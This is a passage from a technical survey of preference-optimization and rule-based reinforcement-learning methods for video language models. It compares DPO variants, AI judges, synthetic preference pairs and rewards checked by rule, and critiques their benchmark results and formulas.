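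Both judges detect that the last answer contradicts the caption. The strict judge can choose only one answer, and it is false. The true answer has a one-in-three chance of being rejected, in which case DPO trains the policy to prefer a falsehood to an accurate detail. With the lenient judge, the chosen answer contains a false claim two times out of three. Better reading would not help either judge, because nothing in the caption distinguishes the first answer from the second.

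A judge that received the same ten frames would also miss the glass. Captions lose further information because the writer leaves out things that the frames show. In LLaVA-Hound-DPO, ChatGPT wrote the questions from the captions, so the caption normally covered the main point of each answer. Omissions therefore matter mostly for additional details, where video models also tend to invent things. In VLM-RLAIF, the judge received the video as well as the narrative, so it could in principle have detected an omission.

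Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, ChatGPT, against GPT-4V, which scored answers directly from the frames. They took 200 videos from each of the three sources, each with one answer that ChatGPT preferred and one that it did not. They ran GPT-4V through Azure, whose filtering left 490 videos with scores for both answers. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.47, so one set accounts for about 22 percent of the variation in the other. Excluding ties, the two models scored the same answer higher in more than 70 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

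The group called this cautious support for the method, but even that overstates the evidence, because no person judged any of the answers. GPT-4V had also written the captions, so if it misread a scene once, it could easily misread it again, and the two judges would then agree on the error. However, only ChatGPT received a reference answer, which may have lowered the agreement for reasons unrelated to the captions.

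Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoJudge*, later compared judges that read descriptions with judges that received frames. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open video model, wrote detailed descriptions for text-only Qwen3 models, and video models of several sizes judged the same answers from frames. On LongVideoBench, a test with known correct answers, the measure was how often a judge rated the correct answer above a wrong one:

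| Judge | Input | Correct answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Description | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | Description | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | Description | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Frames | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Frames | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Frames | 71% |

A small judge did better with a good description than with the frames, so using captions in 2024 looks sensible given the video models available. The 72B model judged better from frames than any text-only judge did from the 72B model's descriptions, which suggests that the descriptions left out some evidence. The text-only judges were also much smaller, so part of the gap may come from size, although larger text-only judges did no better on this test. Waheed and colleagues add that the resources used to write the descriptions should be counted as part of running such a judge.

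### ChatGPT as teacher and examiner

The scores from 2024 have a further problem, because language models from the same family supplied the training signal and graded the test answers. Zhang and colleagues disclosed part of this problem by grading the same models with three versions of ChatGPT. The average accuracy of LLaVA-Hound-DPO was 82.03, 70.75 or 77.61 percent, depending on the version. This 11-point spread is larger than the 8-point gain from DPO. However, the ranking of the models changed little, and DPO produced a gain of between 7 and 10 points under every version. Comparisons within one table are therefore reasonably safe, but comparisons between papers that used different versions mean very little.

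The group also wrote a new set of test questions from GPT-4V captions. The version of ChatGPT that had scored the training answers also scored the test answers, with the caption as evidence in both cases. On videos from the three training sources, average accuracy rose from 66.1 to 75.5 percent, but the average score rose only from 3.03 to 3.17. Answers that scored 3 or more counted as correct, and the same threshold had separated chosen from rejected answers in training. DPO may have moved many answers just over that threshold without making them much better.

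*VideoPASTA* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2025) tested the method on seven newer benchmarks, most of which have answer keys. On VideoMME, where guessing gives 25 percent, LLaVA-Hound-DPO scored 34.2 percent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.2 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro does far better than LLaVA-Hound-DPO even without the video. The models of 2024 were poor by current standards, and their scores are now only of historical interest.

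Kulkarni and Fazli also applied the LLaVA-Hound form of DPO to four newer models. Of the 28 resulting scores (four models on seven benchmarks), 23 fell and five rose. InternVL2.5, for example, lost 5.6 points on MVBench, a test of varied video skills. These results count against reusing the old pairs, but they are weaker evidence against captions, because the pairs contain answers from an older, weaker model and a policy may learn little from mistakes it no longer makes. Kulkarni and Fazli were also promoting a rival method, in which each model wrote its own training answers.

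### ISR-DPO: repeated self-judging

ISR-DPO (June 2024), from the same group as VLM-RLAIF, again used self-judging, this time over many rounds. Each round of DPO worsened the known faults of self-judges by increasing their reliance on plausible language and their bias toward long answers.

Their remedy was a description that the model revises in every round:

$$c_t \sim \pi_t(V, c_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$, $V$ the video and $c_{t-1}$ the description from the previous round. The model writes two answers, revises its description, and uses the video and the new description to pick the better answer. Ahn and colleagues started from the LLaVA-Hound model and its preference data, and continued to the ninth round on the same 17,000 videos and questions.

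A comparison model went through the same loop without descriptions. In the ninth round, it described a long jumper as a sprinter crossing the finish line, in a long paragraph about determination and exertion. The ISR-DPO model described the run-up, the jump and the landing in sand, in about two thirds as many words. When asked the weight of a discus that the video labels as 1.5 kg, the comparison model gave three different wrong weights.

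To test this judge, fifteen annotators who could see frames and a reference answer compared two answers to each of 100 questions. The judge agreed with them 75 percent of the time with descriptions and 59 percent without, which is not far above chance. With only 100 questions, each figure could be off by almost ten points, but the difference is probably real.

Giving the judge written descriptions, revised each round, improved accuracy only slightly. Averaged over seven question-answering tests, accuracy rose from 70.2 percent in the first round to 77.0 percent in the ninth. Without descriptions it reached 75.6 percent, so they contributed about 1.4 points of the 6.8-point gain. Writing a new description each round, instead of revising the old one, led to lower accuracy than using none on two of the seven tests.

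ChatGPT-style marking also seems to have overstated the overall improvement. In Kulkarni and Fazli's retest, this method (under its earlier name, i-SRT) averaged 45.0 percent over seven benchmarks, compared with 44.4 percent for LLaVA-Hound-DPO.

### Oracle-RLAIF: rankings in place of scores

*Oracle-RLAIF* (Shi, Glatt and colleagues, October 2025) replaces the trained reward model with an "oracle" that only has to rank a group of answers. A reward model has to give sensible scores to any answer the policy might produce, and training one takes preferences, descriptions and compute. Any capable model can serve as the oracle without further training. Shi, Glatt and colleagues used GPT-4o and gave it the same frames as the policy, so this method also needs no captions. The oracle still misses anything that those frames don't show.

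Starting from the published VLM-SFT model, they sampled five answers to each of about 99,000 prompts and passed twice over the data. GPT-4o ranked the answers from best to worst. A second ranking came from the policy itself, which orders the answers by the probability it gives them. The modified loss, GRPO$_{\text{rank}}$, keeps the clipped GRPO objective but computes the advantage from the mismatch between the two rankings:

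$$\delta_i = 1 - \frac{D(\hat r_i)}{D(r_i)}, \qquad A_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \delta_j - \delta_i$$

$K$ is the number of answers, and $r_i$ and $\hat r_i$ are the ranks that GPT-4o and the policy give answer $i$, counted from zero. The function $D$ falls as the rank number grows, so mistakes about the best answers matter most. For ranks 0 to 4, the paper's worked values of $D$ are 1, 0.79, 0.67, 0.58 and 0.52. They fit $D(r) = \log_2(2+r)/(1+r)$, but the printed formula divides by the logarithm instead of multiplying by it. When GPT-4o ranks an answer first, the penalty $\delta$ is 0 if the policy also ranks it first, 0.21 if it ranks it second and 0.48 if it ranks it last.

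The sign of the update is unclear. If the policy ranks the best answer last, that answer gets the largest penalty and therefore the lowest advantage. Ordinary GRPO maximises its objective, which would make the best answer even less likely. The paper describes the update as maximising the objective in one passage and minimising it in another, and only minimising would make this answer more likely. Anyone reusing the method would need to check the code.

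The results below are accuracies in percent. A language model graded the answers in the first three tests. Video-MME, written as VideoMME in earlier comparisons, is multiple choice and is limited here to short and medium videos.

| Model | MSVD-QA | MSRVTT-QA | ActivityNet-QA | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-SFT, the common starting point | 67.2 | 52.4 | 44.1 | 37.5 |
| VLM-RLAIF as published in 2024 | 76.4 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 36.9 |
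| VLM-RLAIF as retrained by Shi and colleagues | 68.5 | 54.2 | 46.1 | – |
| Oracle-DPO (GPT-4o picks the better of two answers) | 64.7 | 53.2 | 40.1 | 41.4 |
| Oracle-RLAIF | 73.5 | 60.8 | 48.0 | 43.2 |

Oracle-RLAIF did better than the retrained VLM-RLAIF on all three tests graded by a language model, but it did not reach the VLM-RLAIF scores published in 2024. Shi and colleagues could not reproduce those scores. Some of the original scripts were missing, and the team had left out ActivityNet captions that the original reward model used in training.

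For Video-MME, Shi and colleagues tested the published VLM-RLAIF model itself, so a failed replication cannot explain the result. The model scored slightly below the one it had started from. On questions about time it scored 38.8 percent, against 48.2 percent for VLM-SFT, although temporal understanding had been its largest gain on the test of descriptions marked by a language model. Shi and colleagues suspect that the reward model rewarded superficial features such as length or certain keywords. They did not test this, but it fits the ISR-DPO results on self-judging.

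It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from ranking, because Oracle-RLAIF also uses a far stronger judge than VLM-RLAIF did. Oracle-DPO, which uses the same judge, achieved 3.9 of the 5.7 points gained on Video-MME, but it learned from only two answers per question, compared with five for Oracle-RLAIF. When PaliGemma 2, an open model with 10 billion parameters, replaced GPT-4o as the oracle, Video-MME accuracy fell from 43.2 to 39.9 percent. Shi and colleagues also used the old VLM-RLAIF reward model to rank the answers, and GPT-4o matched or beat it on every test they tried.

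## Preference pairs designed to teach time and motion, 2025 to 2026

The AI-feedback methods of 2024 relied on a judge to pick the better answer, often with the help of a caption. From January 2025, several research groups instead chose a mistake first, such as a reversed order of events, and then produced an answer or a video that contained it. The label is known from how the pair was made, so no judge has to detect the mistake, but the researchers have to guess which mistakes matter.

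Most of these methods keep DPO or alter it slightly. To compare them, write $h$ for the reward that DPO implies for an answer $y$ to a question $q$ about a video $V$:

$$h(V, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid V, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid V, q)}$$

The ordinary DPO loss on one pair is then $-\log \sigma\big(h(V, y_c) - h(V, y_r)\big)$.

### Withholding the relevant frames

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models*, create rejected answers by withholding evidence from the model. They select a segment of a video, caption its frames with an image model, and use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write questions from the captions. The model to be trained then answers each question twice. It receives the segment's frames for the chosen answer, and either frames from the rest of the video or a random part of the segment for the rejected one. During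 training, the prompt contains the video, and the model has to find the relevant moment itself.

Less evidence usually leads to a worse answer, but a model can guess correctly from the wrong frames. GPT-4o-mini therefore reads the segment's captions and removes pairs in which the rejected answer is better, the chosen answer is false or the question is ambiguous. The method thus still uses a judge that reads captions. The open model LongVA-7B gained 2.9 points on LongVideoBench with this filter and 1.2 points without it.

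The loss adds a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen answer to DPO, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, with $\alpha = 0.5$ for LongVA. After training on 10,000 pairs, LongVA's accuracy rose from 51.3 to 54.2 percent on LongVideoBench, from 58.8 to 61.7 percent on MLVU, another test of long videos, and from 52.6 to 55.1 percent on Video-MME. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone gave 52.7, 58.9 and 53.9 percent, in the same order. The contrast with rejected answers therefore accounts for about half of the gain on LongVideoBench and Video-MME, and almost all of it on MLVU.

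Li and colleagues got the best results from an equal mix of irrelevant and incomplete evidence. Using only one kind did not raise the MLVU score.

### Asking for specific mistakes

VideoPASTA (Kulkarni and Fazli, April 2025) prompts the model to make specific errors. A spatial error might describe a half-hidden object as fully visible. A temporal error might present consecutive actions as simultaneous, and a cross-frame error might describe a car as new when it reappears from another angle.

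InternVL2.5-38B, a larger open model, writes ten questions about each of 3,000 videos. The model being trained gives a careful answer to each question from densely sampled frames. It also gives three faulty answers from one frame per second, each under an instruction to make one kind of error. A filter based on Qwen2.5-32B keeps 7,020 of the resulting 90,000 candidate pairs. Because Qwen2.5-32B reads only text, it can confirm that two answers contradict each other, but not that the chosen answer is true of the video.

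The loss weights the three groups of pairs separately:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{temporal}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-frame}}$$

Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 0.5 to 1.9 points and InternVL2.5-8B gained 3.6 to 4.1. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone changed most scores by less than half a point.

The deliberate errors seem to contribute less than the method's name suggests. When the model produced its faulty answers from frames sampled as densely as those for its careful answers, training left Qwen2.5-VL within 0.4 points of its starting score on six of the seven benchmarks. Most of the gain depended on giving the model fewer frames for its faulty answers, much as in Temporal Preference Optimization.

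The gain also depended on which model wrote the questions and which answered them. InternVL2.5-8B gained 3.9 points on average when it answered the larger model's questions, 2.2 when Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered them, and 0.7 when InternVL2.5-8B wrote both the questions and the answers. A policy apparently learns more from mistakes in its own style, and part of the improvement comes from the larger model's questions.

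Kulkarni and Fazli also found that training on only one kind of preference pair can weaken other skills. Training Qwen2.5-VL on the temporal pairs alone raised its score on Video-MME's temporal questions from 35.0 to 44.0 percent, but lowered its scores on questions about actions by 4.8 points and objects by 4.6 points. Training on all three kinds of pair raised all of these scores.

### Comparing videos as well as answers

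A visual preference pair prevents the policy from lowering the DPO loss through wording alone. It keeps the answer fixed and changes the video:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{visual}} = -\log \sigma\big(h(V_c, y) - h(V_r, y)\big)$$

The answer $y$ is true of $V_c$ and false of $V_r$. Both sides of the pair have the same text, so they differ only in their frames.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VistaDPO*, used visual pairs at three scales. Annotators went through 3,878 videos and marked the time range, key frame and objects relevant to some 7,200 questions. The policy learns to find the correct answer more likely with the right video than with an unrelated one, with the relevant clip than with another part of the same video, and with the key frame than with a copy that hides the important object. On the text side, each correct answer competes with two rejected ones. One has the right subject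 but a wrong detail (weight 0.7), and the other has nothing to do with the video (weight 0.3). A further term compares the policy with the reference token by token. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{object}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$$

On VideoHallucer, which tests for invented content, this raised Video-LLaVA's overall score from 17.8 to 54.3 percent. Plain DPO on the same annotated data reached 38.1 percent, so more than half of the gain came from the data, without any change to the loss. Adding a whole-video comparison to the response term raised the score by 6.8 points, and adding the clip, object and token terms raised it by another 7.7.

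Huang and colleagues also reversed the videos in the temporal part of VideoHallucer and changed the answers to match. Video-LLaVA's accuracy fell sharply on the reversed videos before VistaDPO training, but only slightly after it. They also report that reversed videos make better rejected examples than unrelated ones, with scores of 67.2 and 54.3 percent. Both figures match the method's main results on two different benchmarks, so they may appear in this comparison by mistake.

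### Generating videos that differ only in the action

A policy can reject an unrelated video by its scenery, without looking at what anyone does. Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *CounterVid*, therefore generated videos that share a scene and differ in the action:

1. They take one frame from a real clip.
2. Anthropic's Claude proposes several actions that could begin from that frame, and removes implausible or near-identical ones.
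3. An image editor draws the scene as it would look after each action. Claude checks the picture and, if necessary, rewrites the editing instruction, for up to five attempts.
4. A video generator produces a clip of about three seconds that leads from the original frame to the edited one.

Suppose the original frame shows a man at a desk with a closed notebook and an unlit lamp. In clip A he opens the notebook, and in clip B he switches on the lamp. Each clip can be used alone for questions about the action, and the two can be played in sequence for questions about order.

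| Kind of pair | Same on both sides | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, text | Clip A; "What does the man do?" | "He opens the notebook." | "He switches on the lamp." |
| Action, visual | "What does the man do?" "He opens the notebook." | Clip A | Clip B |
| Order, text | A then B; "What does the man do, in order?" | "He opens the notebook, then switches on the lamp." | "He switches on the lamp, then opens the notebook." |
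| Order, visual | "What does the man do, in order?" "He opens the notebook, then switches on the lamp." | A then B | B then A |

The combined objective, MixDPO, adds the DPO loss on the text pairs to the visual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{visual}}, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

CounterVid contains 26,167 pairs, 70 percent of them visual. Generating them took about 3,000 GPU-hours.

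Both clips in a pair are synthetic, and each is right for one answer and wrong for another, so looking generated does not by itself show which clip to choose. Flaws tied to particular actions still could, and Poppi and colleagues do not rule this out. Both clips also start from the same frame, so when B follows A, the notebook is suddenly closed again. This prevents the policy from working out the order from the state of the notebook, but real scenes don't reset between actions.

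Even here the labels can be wrong. Ten people reviewed 300 held-out examples and judged 87.8 percent of the labels correct, 6.8 percent ambiguous and 5.4 percent wrong. Among the 46 examples with a doubtful label or poor picture quality, the most common problem was that the generator had not produced the requested action.

Training on both text and visual pairs raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 57.8 to 66.2 percent on CounterVid's own test questions, and InternVL3-9B from 53.8 to 74.0 percent. With text pairs alone, the models reached 63.9 and 72.0 percent, so the visual pairs added about two points. They helped more on questions that required listing actions in order, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.8 percent with them and 37.1 percent without. For the larger InternVL3-14B, visual pairs added an average of only 0.6 points.

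VidHalluc, another group's benchmark, is a stronger test because it uses real videos. On its temporal-order questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 82.7 to 90.5 percent with MixDPO and to 87.8 percent with text pairs alone. InternVL3-9B's score rose from 39.3 to 88.8 percent. A gain that large may come partly from learning to format an ordered list, which the training data also required.

Poppi and colleagues compared their method with another in which the rejected videos were cropped or shuffled copies of the chosen one. Training with that other method lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on CounterVid's test to 47.5 percent. Training on shuffled frames apparently does little to help a model recognize which action took place.

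### Putting the time interval into the objective

When a model says that an event lasts from 10 to 15 seconds, the two times make up only a few tokens of the response. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Factorized Learning for Temporally Grounded Video-Language Models*, gave them a separate term, in a method from December 2025 called factorized preference optimization. Their model, D²VLM, generates a special evidence token for each event and compares it with every frame. The resulting similarity $s_t$, between 0 and 1, serves as the probability that frame $t$ belongs to the event. The probability of an interval from frame $a$ to frame $b$ is

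$$p_g(a, b) = \prod_{a \le t \le b} s_t \prod_{t < a \text{ or } t > b} (1 - s_t)$$

Take five frames with similarities 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The interval covering frames 2 and 3 has a probability of 0.47. Moving it one frame later lowers the probability to 0.013. The score of a complete response $R$ adds the logarithms of these interval probabilities to those of the ordinary tokens:

$$\log \pi(R) = \sum_i \log p(R_i \mid V, q, R_{<i}) + \sum_k \log p_g(a_k, b_k)$$

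The loss is $-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(R_c) - \log \pi(R_r)\big)$. Unlike the usual DPO loss, this formula contains no reference policy.

Zeng and colleagues created rejected responses by adding errors to correct answers from E.T. Instruct 164K, a training set with timed events. They shifted an event's time interval, deleted or added an event, merged several events into one, or distorted or repeated a description. They argue that withholding frames, as Li and colleagues do, doesn't guarantee a worse answer or show what is wrong with it. Editing an annotation does both, provided the annotation was correct to begin with.

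With this training, the 3.8-billion-parameter model's average F1 score for locating events on E.T. Bench rose from 39.5 to 42.3. F1 penalises both missed and invented events. On captioning tasks, F1 for timing rose from 35.0 to 37.5, while the similarity of the text to reference captions rose only from 21.2 to 21.8. The experiment compares the model with and without the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the interval term itself contributes. A comparison with ordinary DPO on the same damaged answers would have shown this.

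### Degrees of error

A caption that omits a hand movement is incomplete, while one that invents a movement is false. Ordinary DPO treats both simply as rejected. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, published a graded version in September 2026 for captions of limb movements. They started with captions that experts had checked, introduced one kind of error into a single shot, and assigned it a severity $\Delta S$:

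| Change to the caption | Severity |
|---|---|
| Remove "left" or "right" | 0.5 |
| Alter a detail of the movement | 0.5 |
| Leave out a movement | 1 |
| Swap left and right | 1.5 |
| Invent a movement | 2 |

Severity enters the loss as a weight and as a margin that the chosen caption has to clear:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1 + \alpha\,\Delta S)\,\log \sigma\big(h(V, y_c) - h(V, y_r) - \gamma\,\Delta S\big)$$

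with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, plus a term for imitating the chosen caption. These settings make the grades fairly gentle. When the two rewards are equal, an invented movement pushes the policy about 30 percent harder than a missing "left" does. Every pair also pushes harder than in plain DPO, by 10 to 44 percent. Some of the benefit could therefore come from stronger training overall, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two requires further controls.

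They trained three base models on 125,000 pairs and tested them on their own benchmark, FlexBench, which scores models from −100 to 100 and deducts points for false claims. Qwen3-8B scored 19.6 before training, 19.7 with DPO and 23.1 with graded preferences. Training it only to imitate the correct captions gave 21.1, also higher than DPO. The other two base models scored 2.0 and 2.7 points higher with graded preferences than with DPO, and the advantage held in all three training runs. However, FlexBench uses the same grading scheme as the graded-preference training loss, which favours that method.

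Errors deliberately added to captions are useful only if the policy has to look at the video to spot them. Wang and colleagues asked ten people to identify the altered caption in 500 pairs, and they were right 49.6 percent of the time, no better than chance. A language model can pick up statistical patterns that people miss, so training a text-only classifier on the same pairs would be a stricter test.

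### Transfer to ordinary video questions

Four of the six methods have results on Video-MME, which covers many subjects and kinds of question. The table shows scores before and after training, in percent unless marked otherwise.

| Method | Base model | Training data | Test of the targeted skill | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Preference Optimization | LongVA-7B | 10,000 pairs | LongVideoBench: 51.3 → 54.2 | 52.6 → 55.1 |
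| Temporal Preference Optimization | LLaVA-Video-7B | 10,000 pairs | LongVideoBench: 58.2 → 60.1 | 63.3 → 65.6 |
| VideoPASTA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7,020 pairs | TempCompass: 71.7 → 72.3 | 62.2 → 64.1 |
| VideoPASTA | InternVL2.5-8B | 7,020 pairs | TempCompass: 68.3 → 71.9 | 57.9 → 62.0 |
| VistaDPO | Video-LLaVA-7B | 7,200 questions | VideoHallucer: 17.8 → 54.3 | – |
| Factorized preference optimization | D²VLM-3.8B | Built from E.T. Instruct 164K | E.T. Bench grounding F1: 39.5 → 42.3 | – |
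| CounterVid | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26,167 pairs | CounterVid: 57.8 → 66.2 | 61.4 → 61.5 |
| CounterVid | InternVL3-9B | 26,167 pairs | CounterVid: 53.8 → 74.0 | 64.8 → 64.7 |
| Graded preferences | Qwen3-8B | 125,000 pairs | FlexBench score: 19.6 → 23.1 | 61.7 → 62.7 |

CounterVid has the largest gap between results on its own test, where it gained 8 and 20 points, and on Video-MME, where it gained almost nothing. Training on graded preferences raised Video-MME scores by about one point, but plain DPO on the same captions produced more than half of that gain.

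The gains from Temporal Preference Optimization and VideoPASTA are larger, but not all of them were reproduced. When Kulkarni and Fazli retested the published LLaVA-Video model from Li and colleagues, it scored 62.4 percent on Video-MME, the same as the model it had started from. They used at most 32 frames per video, which may have hidden a benefit that appears with longer inputs. Applying the same method to four other models raised their Video-MME scores by 1.0 to 2.1 points.

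VistaDPO's results on ordinary questions come from older tests graded by a language model. It raised Video-LLaVA's score from 59.0 to 76.9 percent on MSRVTT-QA and from 45.3 to 55.0 percent on ActivityNet-QA. LLaVA-Hound's version of DPO raised the MSRVTT-QA score to 70.2 percent but lowered the ActivityNet-QA score to 40.9 percent.

Side effects depend on the base model. CounterVid training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on matching captions to videos in TempCompass, a test of temporal understanding, from 76.2 to 80.2 percent, but lowered InternVL3-9B's from 76.7 to 69.5 percent.

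## Rewards checked by rule, from 2025

DPO-style methods train a policy on a fixed set of answer pairs. When a question about a video has a known answer, a short program can instead grade every response the policy writes during training. Researchers took up this idea after DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. This text model learned to write long chains of reasoning through GRPO, with rules that checked only the final answer and the output format. By April, three groups had published video versions.

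A rule checks a response against the answer key alone, so it avoids the cost of running an AI judge and the judge's mistakes about what the video shows. A longer or more confident response normally earns no extra reward. But any errors in the key carry over into the reward.

### Turning an answer key into a reward

Feng, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Video-R1*, used a different rule for each type of answer:

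| Type of answer | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1 for the correct option, otherwise 0 | Key B, answer B: 1 |
| Exact number | 1 for the exact value, otherwise 0 | Key 7, answer 6: 0 |
| Estimated quantity | One minus the relative error | True distance 8 m, answer 6 m: 0.75 |
| Text visible in the picture | Lower as the word error rate rises | One wrong word in five: error rate 0.2 |
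| Short free text | Average of three ROUGE scores, which count shared words and word sequences | See below |

The rule for free text is the weakest. If the reference is "He opens the door", the false answer "He closes the door" shares three of its four words and one of its three word pairs. It scores 0.61, above the 0.5 that Feng and colleagues suggest as a possible threshold for treating a free-text answer as correct. They limited free-text questions to a small part of their data.

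Most methods add a format reward of 1 if the response puts its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags, and 0 otherwise. Sadhu and Cooper gave format a weight of only 0.2. Their parser accepts a letter only if it is one of the options, and they added guards against responses that repeat the instructions to gain credit. *TimeLens2* (2026), a method for locating events, subtracts one point when the program cannot read the answer. The Qwen team uses prompts to get the right format and gives no reward for it.

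Adding several rewards together can hide differences between responses. A response that earns 1 for one quality and 0 for another has the same total as one with the opposite scores, so GRPO gives both the same advantage. *TiTok* (2026), which locates events using both pictures and sound, therefore replaces GRPO with a variant designed to distinguish such responses.

For the order of events, Sadhu and Cooper used a score based on Kendall's $\tau$, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

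$$r_{\text{order}} = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}, \qquad \tau = \frac{n_{+} - n_{-}}{n_{+} + n_{-}}$$

Here $n_{+}$ is the number of pairs of events in the right order and $n_{-}$ the number in the wrong order. Suppose a cook cuts, fries, seasons and serves, and the response swaps frying and seasoning. Five of the six pairs are right, so $\tau$ is 0.67 and the reward is 0.83. If the response instead leaves out serving but orders the other events correctly, all three pairs that involve serving count as wrong and the reward is 0.5. If pairs with missing events were not counted as wrong, a policy could get the maximum reward by naming only two events whose order was obvious.

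For the time of an event, the usual reward is intersection over union (IoU), the time that the predicted interval $P$ and the true interval $T$ share, divided by the total time they cover:

$$r_{\text{IoU}} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}$$

If the predicted interval is 10 to 20 seconds and the correct one is 12 to 24 seconds, they share 8 of the 14 seconds they cover together, so the reward is 0.57. The reward is zero whenever the intervals don't overlap, so a prediction one second away from the correct interval earns the same as one ten minutes away.

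Researchers have extended the rule to harder tasks. To locate an object in both time and space, *Efficient Spatio-Temporal Grounding with Multimodal Large Models* (2026) adds the average overlap between predicted and true boxes, measured over the seconds that the two intervals share. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding with Confidence*, treat events that occur several times. Their model proposes a set of intervals, scores its confidence in each one, and keeps those above a threshold. The reward is

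$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Recall} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{F1} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{IoU}$$

Recall is the share of true occurrences that the full set of proposals covers after near-duplicates are removed. F1 and IoU apply to the intervals the model keeps. Each proposal can match only one occurrence, so one long interval cannot count as a match for several. Reinforcement learning raised F1 at an overlap threshold of 0.5 by 2.85 points over supervised fine-tuning, while the average number of proposals fell from 11.2 to 9.0. Chen and colleagues used benchmark results to help choose the final model and its confidence threshold, which probably makes the scores somewhat too high.

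### Video-R1 and the bonus for ordered frames

Feng and colleagues saw two obstacles to repeating DeepSeek's success with video. Few video datasets required much reasoning, and ordinary GRPO did not specifically reward a model for using more than one frame.

The Video-R1-260k training set includes images to make up for the shortage of data. It contains about 116,000 video questions and 146,000 image questions. The image questions cover mathematics, charts, spatial relations, text recognition, and general and expert knowledge. They were meant to teach reasoning skills that the model could then apply to videos.

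Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote a chain of reasoning for each question, and simple rules removed poor or inconsistent chains. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then trained on the remaining 165,000 examples in one supervised pass, followed by 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with at most 16 frames per video.

To encourage the use of frame order, Feng and colleagues modified GRPO and called the result T-GRPO. For each video question, the policy writes eight responses with the frames in order and four with the same frames shuffled. Write $p$ and $\tilde p$ for the shares of correct answers in the two groups. The bonus is

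$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0.3 & \text{if } p \ge \tilde p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every response receives $r_i$, its ordinary reward for answer and format, and a correct response also receives $r_t$. Correct responses between 320 and 512 tokens long receive a further 0.2, to encourage some reasoning without excessive length.

The paper's text describes a bonus for doing better on ordered frames, but the formula also gives the bonus for a tie. If one frame is enough to answer a question, shuffling makes no difference, so the ordered and shuffled groups will often tie and the policy receives the bonus even when it ignores order. *Reasoning as Intersection* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept the same formula, including the bonus for ties.

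The temporal bonus also largely cancels out when GRPO normalises the rewards. Suppose six of the eight ordered responses are correct, all eight follow the format, and none qualifies for the length bonus. Without the temporal bonus, correct responses earn 2 points and wrong ones 1, which gives advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. With it, correct responses earn 2.3 points, but the advantages stay the same because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between the two rewards.

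The temporal bonus can change the update only when the rewards take more than two values, for example because some correct responses also earn the length bonus. Even then the effect may be small. If four of eight responses are correct and two of those have the preferred length, the temporal bonus lowers the advantage of those two from +1.17 to +1.14 and raises that of the other two correct responses from +0.81 to +0.85, so it mostly weakens the effect of the length bonus.

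The ablation nevertheless favours T-GRPO. All scores below are accuracies in percent, measured with 16 frames. VSI-Bench tests spatial reasoning about indoor videos, and VideoMMMU and MMVU test expert knowledge.

| Model | VSI-Bench | VideoMMMU | MMVU | MVBench | TempCompass | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked to reason | 27.7 | 47.8 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 72.2 | 53.1 |
| After supervised start | 31.8 | 47.4 | 61.3 | 59.4 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
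| Video-R1 without images | 32.3 | 45.8 | 60.6 | 60.9 | 69.8 | 53.8 |
| Video-R1 with ordinary GRPO | 32.7 | 48.3 | 62.1 | 61.1 | 71.3 | 54.5 |
| Video-R1 without supervised start | 31.8 | 49.5 | 63.8 | 60.4 | 70.9 | 53.8 |
| Full Video-R1 | 34.6 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 72.6 | 57.4 |

Replacing ordinary GRPO with T-GRPO raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 points, and including images raised it by 3.0. The smallest gain from T-GRPO, 1.3 points, was on TempCompass, the benchmark devoted to temporal understanding. The scores have no margins of error, so some of these differences may be chance. Given the arithmetic above, it is hard to attribute the T-GRPO gains to better use of frame order.

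Feng and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to check for temporal reasoning in responses to questions that required it. It found temporal reasoning in 75.0 percent of responses after training with T-GRPO and 60.2 percent after ordinary GRPO. This measures the reasoning written in the responses, which may differ from how the policy reached its answers.

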